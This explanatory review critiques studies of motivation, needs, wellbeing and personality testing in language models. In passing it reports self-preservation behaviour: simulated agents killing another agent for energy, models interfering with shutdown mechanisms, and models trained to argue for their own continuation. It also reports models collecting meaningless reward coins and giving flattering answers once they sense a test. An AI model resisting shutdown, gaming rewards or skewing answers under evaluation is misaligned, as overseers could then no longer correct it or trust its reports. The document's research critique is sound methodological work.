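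GPT-4o then graded the models' work on seven criteria. Reported motivation correlated with the average grade at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked about it. The highest correlation came from ratings the models gave after the task, when they could see their own answers, so those ratings may partly reflect how well the models thought they had done.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation is a coherent construct that organizes models' behaviour, much as it does in people. They make no claim about inner states or consciousness. But their list of tasks suggests a simpler explanation, that models rated tasks by whether they could and should do them. The list includes 169 tasks that involve physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse on ethical or legal grounds. When models explained their lowest ratings, typical words included "capable", "physical", "illegal"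 and "unethical". A model that rated tasks this way would give stable ratings, choose the feasible tasks and get better grades for them. Some tasks, such as counting to a billion, were impossible because the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens. The researchers do not report whether the correlations hold within a single category, such as programming, which would test this explanation.

Feasibility doesn't fully explain the models' ratings, because they reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. The 162 people surveyed expected a typical human to be keen on this task, but not an AI system. Across the survey's 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with participants' expectations of a human and at 0.39 with their expectations of an AI. In the shelter example, at least, the models' answers seem to reflect how people write about volunteering.

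### "Want" and "able"

Nahum and colleagues also had the models rate each task for interest, challenge, value, mastery (confidence of doing it well) and fear of doing it badly. A factor analysis grouped interest, challenge and value into a "want" factor and mastery and fear into an "able" factor, with more fear giving a lower "able" score. Overall motivation rose with both factors, but more with "want".

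Here the cases were tasks rather than respondents, so the factors describe how models tell tasks apart, not what drives the models. The second factor is also weak in the pooled data. It explains 0.77 of the five units of variance (one per rating), while the first explains 3.81. A common rule keeps only factors above 1, though the researchers say the second factor exceeded 1 in most of the individual models. The pooled ratings look mostly like one general judgement of how attractive a task is, plus a smaller one about whether the model can do it.

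### What a discouraging sentence does

The researchers then added a one-sentence prefix to each task to raise or lower motivation. One prefix promised a $1,000 reward. The "futility" prefix warned that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard". The table gives averages over the five models for some of these prefixes. The last column shows how often the models chose the task with the prefix over one without it.

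| Prefix | Reported motivation | Graded performance (1–7) | Length in tokens | Task chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.4 | 541 | 50% |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.2 | 465 | 12.5% |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.0 | 381 | Not tested |
| Money | 82.4 | 5.2 | 523 | 81% |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.2 | 569 | Not tested |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.9 | 411 | 62% |

Both discouraging prefixes lowered reported motivation, performance and answer length, as expected if they demotivated the models. But "no point in trying hard" can also be read as an instruction. A model trained to do what the user seems to want should then write a shorter, more careless answer, whether or not it has any motivation. Adding a prefix like "a quick answer is fine" would have helped separate these explanations, because it asks for less effort without saying anything discouraging.

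The encouraging prefixes are a bigger problem for the researchers' interpretation. All eight raised average reported motivation, but none raised average performance. Threatening punishment added 12 points to reported motivation but lowered performance more than telling the models that the task was meaningless did. Nahum and colleagues warn against averaging because the models responded differently. But overall performance rose significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of a model and an encouraging prefix, when Gemini was told to compete. Gains in graded effort were a little more common. So tasks with higher ratings got better answers, but raising the rating of the same task mostly didn't improve the answer, as one would expect if the original correlation came from differences between the tasks.

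Reported motivation also did not always match choices. The futility prefix raised GPT-4o's reported motivation from 81.6 to 85.8, but the model chose the supposedly futile task only a quarter of the time. Avoiding a task that is likely to fail is sensible and doesn't require a loss of enthusiasm.

The study gives fair evidence that these models rank tasks in a stable way and that the ranking is somewhat related to what they choose, but a need involves more than this. The researchers never withheld anything from a model or gave it anything, and the $1,000 was only a promise in the prompt.

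### Starving in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami had eight models control agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, while food provides 50. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that an agent dies when its energy runs out. They listed the available actions, including sharing energy, reproducing and killing another agent to take its energy, but set no goal.

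In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

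Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six per condition. That would mean GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference that large, in either direction, would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when the situation was described as only a game. Role-play explains the drop at least as well. A text about two starving strangers, one of whom can kill the other, reads like a survival story, and a model continuing it may well have the character attack. Calling the situation a game changes the kind of story the model is continuing. The researchers also count self-preservation, sharing and reproduction as survival-oriented behaviour, so most of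 the available actions would support their claim.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed a zone of lethal poison, compliance fell to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure either. Even the fully compliant models advanced about 7 squares on average, against 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that many agents died before reaching it. Avoiding the poison may have been a reasonable response to an instruction that the agent couldn't carry out.

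The paper's more modest claim is much easier to accept because human writing is full of people looking for food and avoiding danger, and models trained on it can apply those patterns without being told to survive. This behavior matters for safety whether or not the model needs anything. But the agent's energy is a number in a prompt, and the agent's death does not change the network.

Shutdown seems closer to a threat to the model itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between continuing to run and stopping, and cautions that choosing to continue does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. It also cites work in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Those models may have interfered because shutdown would have prevented them from finishing.

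Developers can also train a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving. In one sample answer, a model asked whether it is alive says that it isn't biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. Researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and the version trained on rewritten answers argued for itself most strongly. When an ordinary model argues for its survival, the arguments could therefore come from examples in its training, though a trained tendency might still affect what the model does.

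### Paying for a preferred conversation

People reveal how much they want something by what they give up for it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) applied this idea to three Claude models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They first asked each model many times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended more towards AI and creativity.

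Each model then explored four virtual rooms containing letters from imaginary users. The letters in one room, the preferred room, were about the model's stated interests. The other three rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. In the first condition, every room was free. In the second, the model received 200 coins after reading four letters, and from then on it cost 20 coins to enter the preferred room but only 2 to enter the criticism room. In the third, entering the preferred room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. The table shows the average share of letters that the models read in their preferred room, over ten sessions per condition. A model that read equally in all four rooms would score 25 per cent.

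| Model | Free | Preferred room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the rooms were free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly chose the topics they had said they liked. The order of the rooms was random, so a habit of going to Room 1 doesn't explain this agreement. This is some evidence of stable preferences, at least in these two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear favourite.

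The results from the cost condition are harder to interpret. A model paid once to enter a room and could then read as much as it liked, and Opus 4 finished most sessions with well over half of its coins unspent. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never gave the coins a purpose, so a model had no reason to save them. The condition therefore doesn't show that Opus 4 gave up anything it valued. The totals also seem to include the first four letters, which the models read before any price applied.

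In the reward condition, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 about its interests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent much of its time walking in and out of the critical room and collected about 1,150 coins per session, although the coins bought nothing. Its preferences may have been weak, or labelling a number as a reward may have been enough to make it maximize that number. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its preferred room. It refused to enter more rooms for coins in one session but kept returning for them in another.

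A preference for talking about consciousness could also be part of the assistant character that these Claude models share. It would then be a real pattern in their behaviour, but not yet a need. To show a need, the experimenters would have to keep a model away from the topic for a while and see whether it then tried harder to reach it.

### A wellbeing scale that moved with the formatting

Tagliabue and Dung also gave a 42-item questionnaire by the psychologist Carol Ryff to the Claude models and to Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama. The questionnaire covers autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Totals run from 42 to 294, and higher scores mean better wellbeing. The researchers adapted items that clearly applied only to humans and asked each item in a new conversation. They chose these four models partly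 because most of the commercial models they tried refused the questions 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

They then added small distractions, such as requiring the model to put its answer in a code block, end each sentence with a mathematical symbol, or judge an unrelated dialogue before answering. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when it had to use a code block, an increase about five times the usual spread between repeat runs. The dialogue raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 210 to 253. A few changes made no significant difference, such as the code block for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but no model's scores were stable across all versions.

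The researchers found it striking that the answers within each version remained coherent, and compare this to a radio jumping from one clear station to another. But their check for coherence is easy to pass. It requires the answers within most of the six areas to be close together after the negatively worded items are reversed, so a model that answered 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to everything would pass perfectly. Its total would be 168, close to Sonnet 4's average of 170 without distractions. An extra task may simply have made the models give fewer neutral answers, which counting the 4s would show. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether either experiment measured welfare. They trust the room experiment more than the questionnaire, and their results support that.

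### What a test of Maslow's hierarchy would need

To test prepotency in a model, as in simulated agents, an experimenter would take something away, give it back later and see whether the model's priorities shift. The test requires something the experimenter can withhold, and choices that serve needs at several levels.

It isn't obvious what a model's lower needs would be. Hunger has no counterpart in a network, and electricity is a poor stand-in for food because a model without power can't choose anything. An experimenter could start with things an agent can lose and still run, such as saved notes (for safety), replies from another agent (for belonging) and time for a topic of its own choice (for self-actualization). These matches are guesses, so the experimenter would first need to check whether losing any of these things changes what the model pursues.

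Suppose an agent has 100 actions to divide among protecting its notes, contacting the other agent and working on its own topic. Each cell in the table gives the number of actions for each, in that order. The numbers are invented to show how the predictions differ.

| Situation | Hierarchy | Unranked wants | No needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything supplied | 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30, 50 |
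| Notes start to disappear | 80, 10, 10 | 50, 19, 31 | 20, 30, 50 |
| Other agent stops replying | 20, 65, 15 | 11, 60, 29 | 20, 30, 50 |
| Everything restored | 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30, 50 |

The third row best distinguishes the first two accounts, because an agent that loses contact will keep protecting its notes if its wants form a hierarchy but will protect them less if its wants are unranked.

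Notes are useful for almost any task, so an agent might protect them first just to do its work well. The experimenter would need a version in which the notes are irrelevant to the task. Effort should also require a real sacrifice, such as a lower score on work the agent has been asked to do. Otherwise the agent would give up nothing by its choices, just as it gives up nothing by spending useless coins.

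A deeper difficulty is that a model learns of a shortage only through its input. A person feels hunger without reading about it, whereas a model told "your energy is critically low" may respond as it would to a line in a story. Showing the shortage only through events, such as missing notes or unanswered messages, would reduce the problem but not remove it. The experimenter could also describe the same losses happening to someone else's agent and ask the model what that agent would do. If the predictions matched the model's own behaviour exactly, the model might only be acting out what it expects of an agent in that position.

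### Which parts of the test exist

Searches of AI preprints found no study that directly tested Maslow's hierarchy on a model's own needs, though one may have been published elsewhere. Existing studies cover some parts of such a test.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Something withheld and supplied | Energy and food in Masumori and Ikegami | The same agents going from plenty to shortage and back, under controlled conditions |
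| Choices at several levels | Four rooms in Tagliabue and Dung | Options that serve different levels of need |
| A cost for choosing | Coins in Tagliabue and Dung | Coins that are worth something to the model |
| Reports to compare with choices | Ratings and task pairs in Nahum and colleagues | A shortage that could change either |
| A predicted shift in priority | None | The whole measurement |

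*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes prompts that could test how a model responds to a graded penalty. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). Another version replaces shutdown with human oversight. If a model gave up the third point only when the shutdown was long enough, the experimenter could estimate how much it would sacrifice to avoid one. But the prompt only describes the shutdown, and trading points against a single penalty can't show how a model ranks several needs.

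Studies that use Maslow's name come less close than these to testing whether models have needs of their own. *MultivationBench* (2026) uses an expanded version of his hierarchy to label the motives behind people's behaviour, and explicitly does not assume that people satisfy the needs in a strict order. Wang and colleagues' simulator includes a needs scenario in which an individual progresses from physiological needs to self-actualization, but that progression is the stated goal of the simulation.

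The Sugarscape world would probably be the easiest to adapt, because its agents already lose energy, send messages and explain their choices. Researchers could give an agent plenty of food for 50 steps, remove the food for 50 and then bring it back, and record how often the agent talks to others or explores at each stage. Some runs should use invented terms for energy and death, to remove the associations with starvation.

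## How answers change with wording, format and assigned role

Claude Opus 4's wellbeing score rose by 26 points when it had to answer the same questions in a code block. Other researchers have tested the reliability of personality questionnaires similarly, by changing one feature, such as the order of the options, and checking whether the score changes. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now outdated. Newer and larger models do better on some of these checks, but their scores can still depend heavily on how the questions are asked and what role the model is playing.

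### Option order and labels

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in three formats taken from earlier studies. One had lettered options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Another had numbered options, starting with 1 for "very much like me". In the third, no options were listed and the models had to answer with a number, with 1 for agree and 5 for disagree. The researchers repeated each format with the scale reversed. The table shows ChatGPT's average scores, from 1 to 5, on two of the five traits.

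| Format | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Lettered options, reversed | 4.03 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.68 | 3.75 |
| Number only, 1 for agree | 2.57 | 2.52 |
| Number only, 5 for agree | 3.60 | 3.55 |

ChatGPT appears very open when it answers with lettered options, but scores below the midpoint for openness when asked only for a number, with 1 for agree. Differences between formats were statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons across the five traits for ChatGPT, and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which reversing the options did not change people's results.

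The two columns are also suspiciously alike, with ChatGPT coming out about as neurotic as it is open in every format. When the lettered options were reversed, its 60 extraversion scores averaged 4.02, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.13. Fifty-nine 4s and one 5 would give exactly these figures, and the neuroticism scores fit the same pattern. ChatGPT was probably choosing "moderately accurate" for almost every statement, regardless of content.

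Some of the gaps in the table may come from the scoring. In the last two rows, ChatGPT's scores are nearly mirror images around the midpoint of 3. This would happen if ChatGPT had expressed the same opinions both times and nobody had converted the numbers to a common direction. Gupta and colleagues do not describe such a conversion. Even so, identical answers to 59 of 60 items would make a personality score meaningless.

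A cleaner way to detect these habits is to shuffle both the order of the options and their letters many times, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did. A model with no bias towards a position or letter would then choose "A" about as often as any other letter. The study also found that, without shuffling, larger models that had not been trained to follow instructions often gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question, so their top choice means very little.

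The order of the answer options can affect a model's answers more than acquiescence does, the bias that questionnaires usually try to control. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), option order had 13 times the effect of acquiescence on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and about four times the effect on the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Negated and reworded items

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, put 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires to 17 models. They first made changes to the prompt that should not affect the answers. When they added a space after a colon, Falcon-7B went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one. When they ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, the 15 models that were better at giving valid answers kept the same answer to only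 60 per cent of the questions on average. GPT-4 kept the same answer to 88 per cent.

The researchers then reversed the meaning of each statement, so a consistent respondent's answer should have changed. Ten of the 15 models changed their answers about as often as random answering would, or less often. All 15 did worse when the researchers reversed the meaning by rewording the statement than when they inserted a word like "not".

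Only the negation test detects a model that says yes to everything. Such a model gets a perfect score for consistency when the options change from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", but it scores zero on negation. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, reached 60 per cent on all four of the study's consistency tests. Shu and colleagues chose that threshold by inspecting the results.

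In ten models, every persona prompt, including "You are a normal person", lowered overall consistency on negated questions. A prompt describing an extravert made answers about extraversion more consistent but answers on other subjects less so.

Paraphrasing test items still affects newer models' answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 versions of each item, and two of the researchers checked them. In the four models with more than 50 billion parameters, rewording the items made the answers vary more than reordering them did. The smaller models showed no significant difference between the two.

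### Item order and conversation history

Tosato and colleagues gave 23 open models 71 items from a Big Five questionnaire and a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, in 250 random orders. Each model answered one item at a time in a continuing conversation, so that earlier items could affect later answers. The software always chose the most probable answer, so any variation came from the order.

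Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on individual questions. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. A trait score averages about nine such answers, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if they varied independently. They may well not, since one early answer can push many later ones in the same direction.

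The researchers suggest that current models lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Variation of that size is thin evidence for such a broad claim, especially as they did not measure how much people's answers change when the items are reordered. Their results for small models are more worrying. They also note that large models may look steady partly because their scores are near the favourable end of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

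Keeping the conversation history made the four largest models more consistent than asking each item separately, but it made the 19 smaller ones much less consistent.

In a comparison that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, asking models to reason before answering generally made their answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues think that models produce a different justification in each run, which leads them to a different number.

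The answers still varied about as much when the researchers rewrote the items to suit a chatbot, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". This weakens the argument that models answer inconsistently only because the questionnaires ask about human experiences that models don't have.

Other work is more favourable to testing. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues that used 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and orders. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, cites Huang and colleagues for the finding that some advanced models give stable Big Five answers across settings. It concludes that the evidence on reliability is mixed and depends on the trait, the test format, the prompt and the model. Reliability therefore has to be checked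 for each combination of test and model. Claude Opus 4.7 came out as INTJ in 99 of 100 runs of one questionnaire, which shows that the result is repeatable on that questionnaire, but not that it would stay the same if the format changed.

### Flattering answers

Social desirability bias has to be tested separately from consistency, because a model can give flattering answers consistently. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) tested for it with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. When the models could infer that they were being tested, their answers shifted towards the favourable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move an average person above about 88 per cent of the population. The bias seemed stronger in the more recent models tested,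 though even those are now old.

Psychologists often check people for this bias by including statements that sound admirable but are rarely true. One example, quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), is "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Some questionnaires have a whole scale for this, such as the six-item "Lie" scale in the version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire that Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave to models in *The Personality Trap* (2026).

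These items are harder to interpret when a chatbot answers them. Post-training may have produced an assistant that almost always admits a mistake when a user points one out, in which case agreeing with a statement about admitting mistakes would be accurate. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying how obvious the test is, comparing answers to a few items with answers to the whole questionnaire.

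### How steady an assigned role is

A role can make a model's answers very repeatable. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about eating disorders. For five of them, scores typically varied between conversations by only 2 to 4 per cent of the average. For 30 per cent of item and condition combinations, all 50 runs produced the same answer. Models that played a healthy person scored near the bottom of the scale, while scores with no assigned role differed so much between models that they covered nearly the whole scale.

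Scores that are consistent across conversations can still change within one. Over nine exchanges on neutral subjects, the patients' scores rose in four of the five models tested. But in *Stable Personas* (2026), self-reports barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Observers' ratings of strongly marked personas fell over the same period, so a model can keep describing its character in the same way while portraying it less strongly.

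Earlier models had more trouble staying in character. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people, and measured their values after conversations on different topics. If a model were stable, a character who valued tradition more than another after one conversation would still do so after the next. All the models were less stable in this way than people are.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

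Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, changed the role, the format and the model's settings. They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and that the researcher was their therapist. They then asked questions from a list written for human therapists, about the client's early years, relationships, self-criticism and future. They reassured the models throughout with lines such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". The sessions ran for up to four weeks. Afterward, still in the role of the client, the models filled in more than 20 psychiatric and personality questionnaires.

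Grok and Gemini answered the therapy questions with life stories based on their training. Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and the later stage, in which human feedback shaped its replies, to having strict parents. ChatGPT talked less about training and more about its users. Claude repeatedly declined to be the client, said it had no feelings or inner experiences, and turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing.

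On the 16Personalities test, ChatGPT came out as INTP-T, Grok as ENTJ-A, and Gemini as INFJ-T or INTJ-T depending on the prompt. The final T or A stands for "turbulent" or "assertive", the website's own scale of worry and confidence. The open models that Fu and colleagues tested with items from the same website mostly came out as ENFJ, so the client role may have made ChatGPT and Gemini look more introverted. The study that assigned this role has no results for the same models without it, so its effect can't be determined.

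The worry and anxiety questionnaires show how much the format mattered. The researchers presented each questionnaire either one item at a time or all at once, and used several modes of each chatbot. Worry scores run from 16 to 80, based on 16 items scored from 1 to 5, and anxiety scores run from 0 to 21.

| Model and mode | Worry, one item at a time | Worry, all at once | Anxiety, one item at a time | Anxiety, all at once |
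|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 80 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 47 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 17 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 27 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76 | 80 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 49 | 26 | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT's extended-thinking mode got the highest possible worry score when it was given the items one at a time and the lowest when it was given them all together. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognized a complete questionnaire, named it and gave answers that showed few or no symptoms. Salecha and colleagues had found the same kind of shift in much older models. Gemini did not react this way, and its Pro version scored 80 on worry when given the whole questionnaire.

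The paper's discussion wrongly describes ChatGPT's anxiety scores as rarely zero and as highest when the questionnaire came in a single prompt. The published scores are zero in all three single-prompt cases.

### Self-model or role

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have learned stable descriptions of themselves as distressed and constrained, and that this goes beyond role-play. They call it "synthetic psychopathology", but do not claim that the models suffer. Grok and Gemini returned to the same few events across dozens of questions, including ones about work and relationships, although the researchers never suggested to them that training was traumatic. The worry and shame in these stories matched high scores on the questionnaires. The therapy questions can't be the whole explanation, because the models produced different stories and Claude produced none. According to the researchers,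 the central story remained recognizable even when a change of mode or format altered the scores.

The differences between models are the most useful evidence in this case. They suggest that each developer's training affects how readily a model accepts the client role and how it behaves in that role. They don't show that Gemini describes itself as anxious or ashamed outside that role.

The consistency of the stories is weaker evidence. A therapy client is expected to have a difficult past, and training is the only past a chatbot can plausibly offer, so several models could arrive at the same theme without hints from the researchers. Once a model has described its training as a childhood, that description can become part of the text it is continuing, and its later answers will tend to build on it. The models that played eating-disorder patients were also very consistent, but that isn't evidence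 that they had eating disorders.

The match with the questionnaires is also less close than the researchers suggest. When items were given one at a time, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 72 out of 72 on a shame questionnaire and Gemini 3.0 Fast scored 1. Khadangi and colleagues report that all three chatbots were relatively low in neuroticism, the Big Five trait that includes a tendency to worry. A model with one settled description of itself should not score low in neuroticism on one test and as high as possible for worry on another.

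The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving the same models the same questionnaires without a role, and again with the role of a contented client on a final visit. High worry scores in all three conditions would support a stable self-model, while scores that changed with the role would support role-play. Until someone runs this test, the assigned role is the simpler explanation for the scores. The life stories could still affect people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, so the researchers' advice that such chatbots should not describe themselves in psychiatric terms makes sense under either explanation.

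### What a tester can do

Gupta and colleagues point out that a self-report question has no correct answer, so a tester can't find the best format by counting right answers. The practical alternative is to average over several formats. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 70 per cent of the time when "agree" is the first option and 30 per cent when it is the last. The average is 50 per cent, so the apparent opinion came entirely from the option's position. A model that agrees 90 and 50 per cent of the time in the same two positions is just as sensitive to position, but its average of 70 per cent suggests a real tendency to agree.

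*CAPE* (2025) tests how answers change with 45 runs of the questionnaire per model, rather than thousands. It uses three versions of each of five features (the temperature, the instructions, the wording of the items, the wording of the options and the order of the options) and runs each version three times.

Positively and negatively keyed items also need equal weight, so that acquiescence cancels out. Shu and colleagues recommend adding negated versions of the questions, which would expose a model that ignores what a statement means. Neither step removes flattery, but the tester can estimate it by comparing scores when the items are given separately and as a full list.

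A neutral topic can reveal other habits of answering. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated societies of models with different personalities, each of which discussed political topics and a neutral one. One result did not appear in a second family of models, and the neutral topic showed that this was because of a difference in response style, not substantive disagreement.

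Finally, the tester should report the spread of the scores along with the average, and state what role the model was playing. ChatGPT's six worry scores average 33 out of 80, but none of the six is close to 33. It is far better to report that the scores ranged from 16 to 80, depending on mode and format, with the model in the role of a therapy client. For a Myers–Briggs type, the tester should report how often each letter came up across all the formats, including those with inconvenient results.

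## Whether test items hang together in models as they do in people

A model could give the same answers in every format and still get a meaningless score, because a questionnaire score is a sum of answers that are assumed to go together. The flatmate agency can add up answers about washing up and cleaning floors because people who do one promptly tend to do the other. Suppose it gave the same test in a shared house where some residents do all the washing up and others do all the cleaning. Residents who agreed with one item would disagree with the other. The items would no longer reflect one trait in this group, so their total would be a poor measure of how tidy anyone is.

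Language models are a new group too, so evidence that a test works in people doesn't show that its items belong together in models.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. When the items are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0. Here are four respondents' scores on three items, with any negatively keyed items already reversed.

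| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. Researchers usually accept 0.7 or more.

Alpha can also be negative, when items tend to correlate negatively with each other. This can happen if respondents differ mainly in acquiescence, because those who agree with everything score high on the positive items and low on the reversed ones.

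A long scale can have a high alpha even if its items are weakly correlated. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The 300-item Big Five questionnaire has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.87. The OEJTS has eight items per scale and would need an average correlation of about 0.45 to match that.

Alpha also depends on how the tester creates the respondents. Suppose a model's answers to three extraversion items vary only at random between runs, each with a variance of 0.2. The item variances add up to 0.6, the total score also has a variance of 0.6, and alpha is 0. The tester then adds a persona prompt to every run. Half of the prompts describe someone outgoing, which raises every answer by 1, and half describe someone shy, which lowers every answer by 1. Each item now has a variance of 1.2, so the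 item variances add up to 3.6, while the total score has a variance of 9.6. Alpha rises to 0.94 because the model can match its answers to a description, although the model without a persona is no more or less extraverted than before.

### Evidence that the scales work in some models

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case for validity. Nature Machine Intelligence published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models on two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and on 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity. They created 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with 25 wordings of the instructions and answer options.

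The biographies covered things like hobbies, family and favourite foods, without naming a Big Five trait. Using them is a fairer test than telling a model to be outgoing, although a detail such as working in an animal shelter is still a hint about personality.

GPT-4o's alphas ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 across the five traits, while those of PaLM 62B, a Google model without post-training, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The two questionnaires also agreed in the best models. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 in GPT-4o and in Flan-PaLM 540B, a larger, post-trained PaLM model. In the models without post-training, it was close to zero. Scores mostly related to the other scales as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression.

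A valid extraversion score should also be fairly independent of the other four traits. Serapio-García and colleagues took the correlation between matching traits, subtracted the average size of the correlations between different traits, and required a difference of at least 0.40. Five of the 18 models met this standard. GPT-4o's difference was 0.48, but its scores on different traits still correlated at about 0.42 on average, ignoring the sign. The traits are only weakly related in people, so they were less distinct even in this model than in people.

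In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) tested models with the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. They gave the models 100 personas and added descriptions aimed at one of 15 scales, such as anxiety or depression. Each description had opposite, weak and strong versions. The strong version for obsessiveness describes someone "haunted by compulsions such as counting and saving unimportant things". In large post-trained models, scores moved in the expected direction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases for strong descriptions and in 95 to 97 per cent for opposite ones. Most models had alphas of around 0.8, similar to those found in people.

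This is good evidence that the MMPI can measure a role that a prompt describes. It is weaker evidence that each scale measures a separate problem, because the researchers' accuracy figure counts only the scale the description targeted. A description of obsessiveness could also have raised the anxiety and depression scores without lowering that figure. The result also doesn't show what a score means when the prompt describes no such problem.

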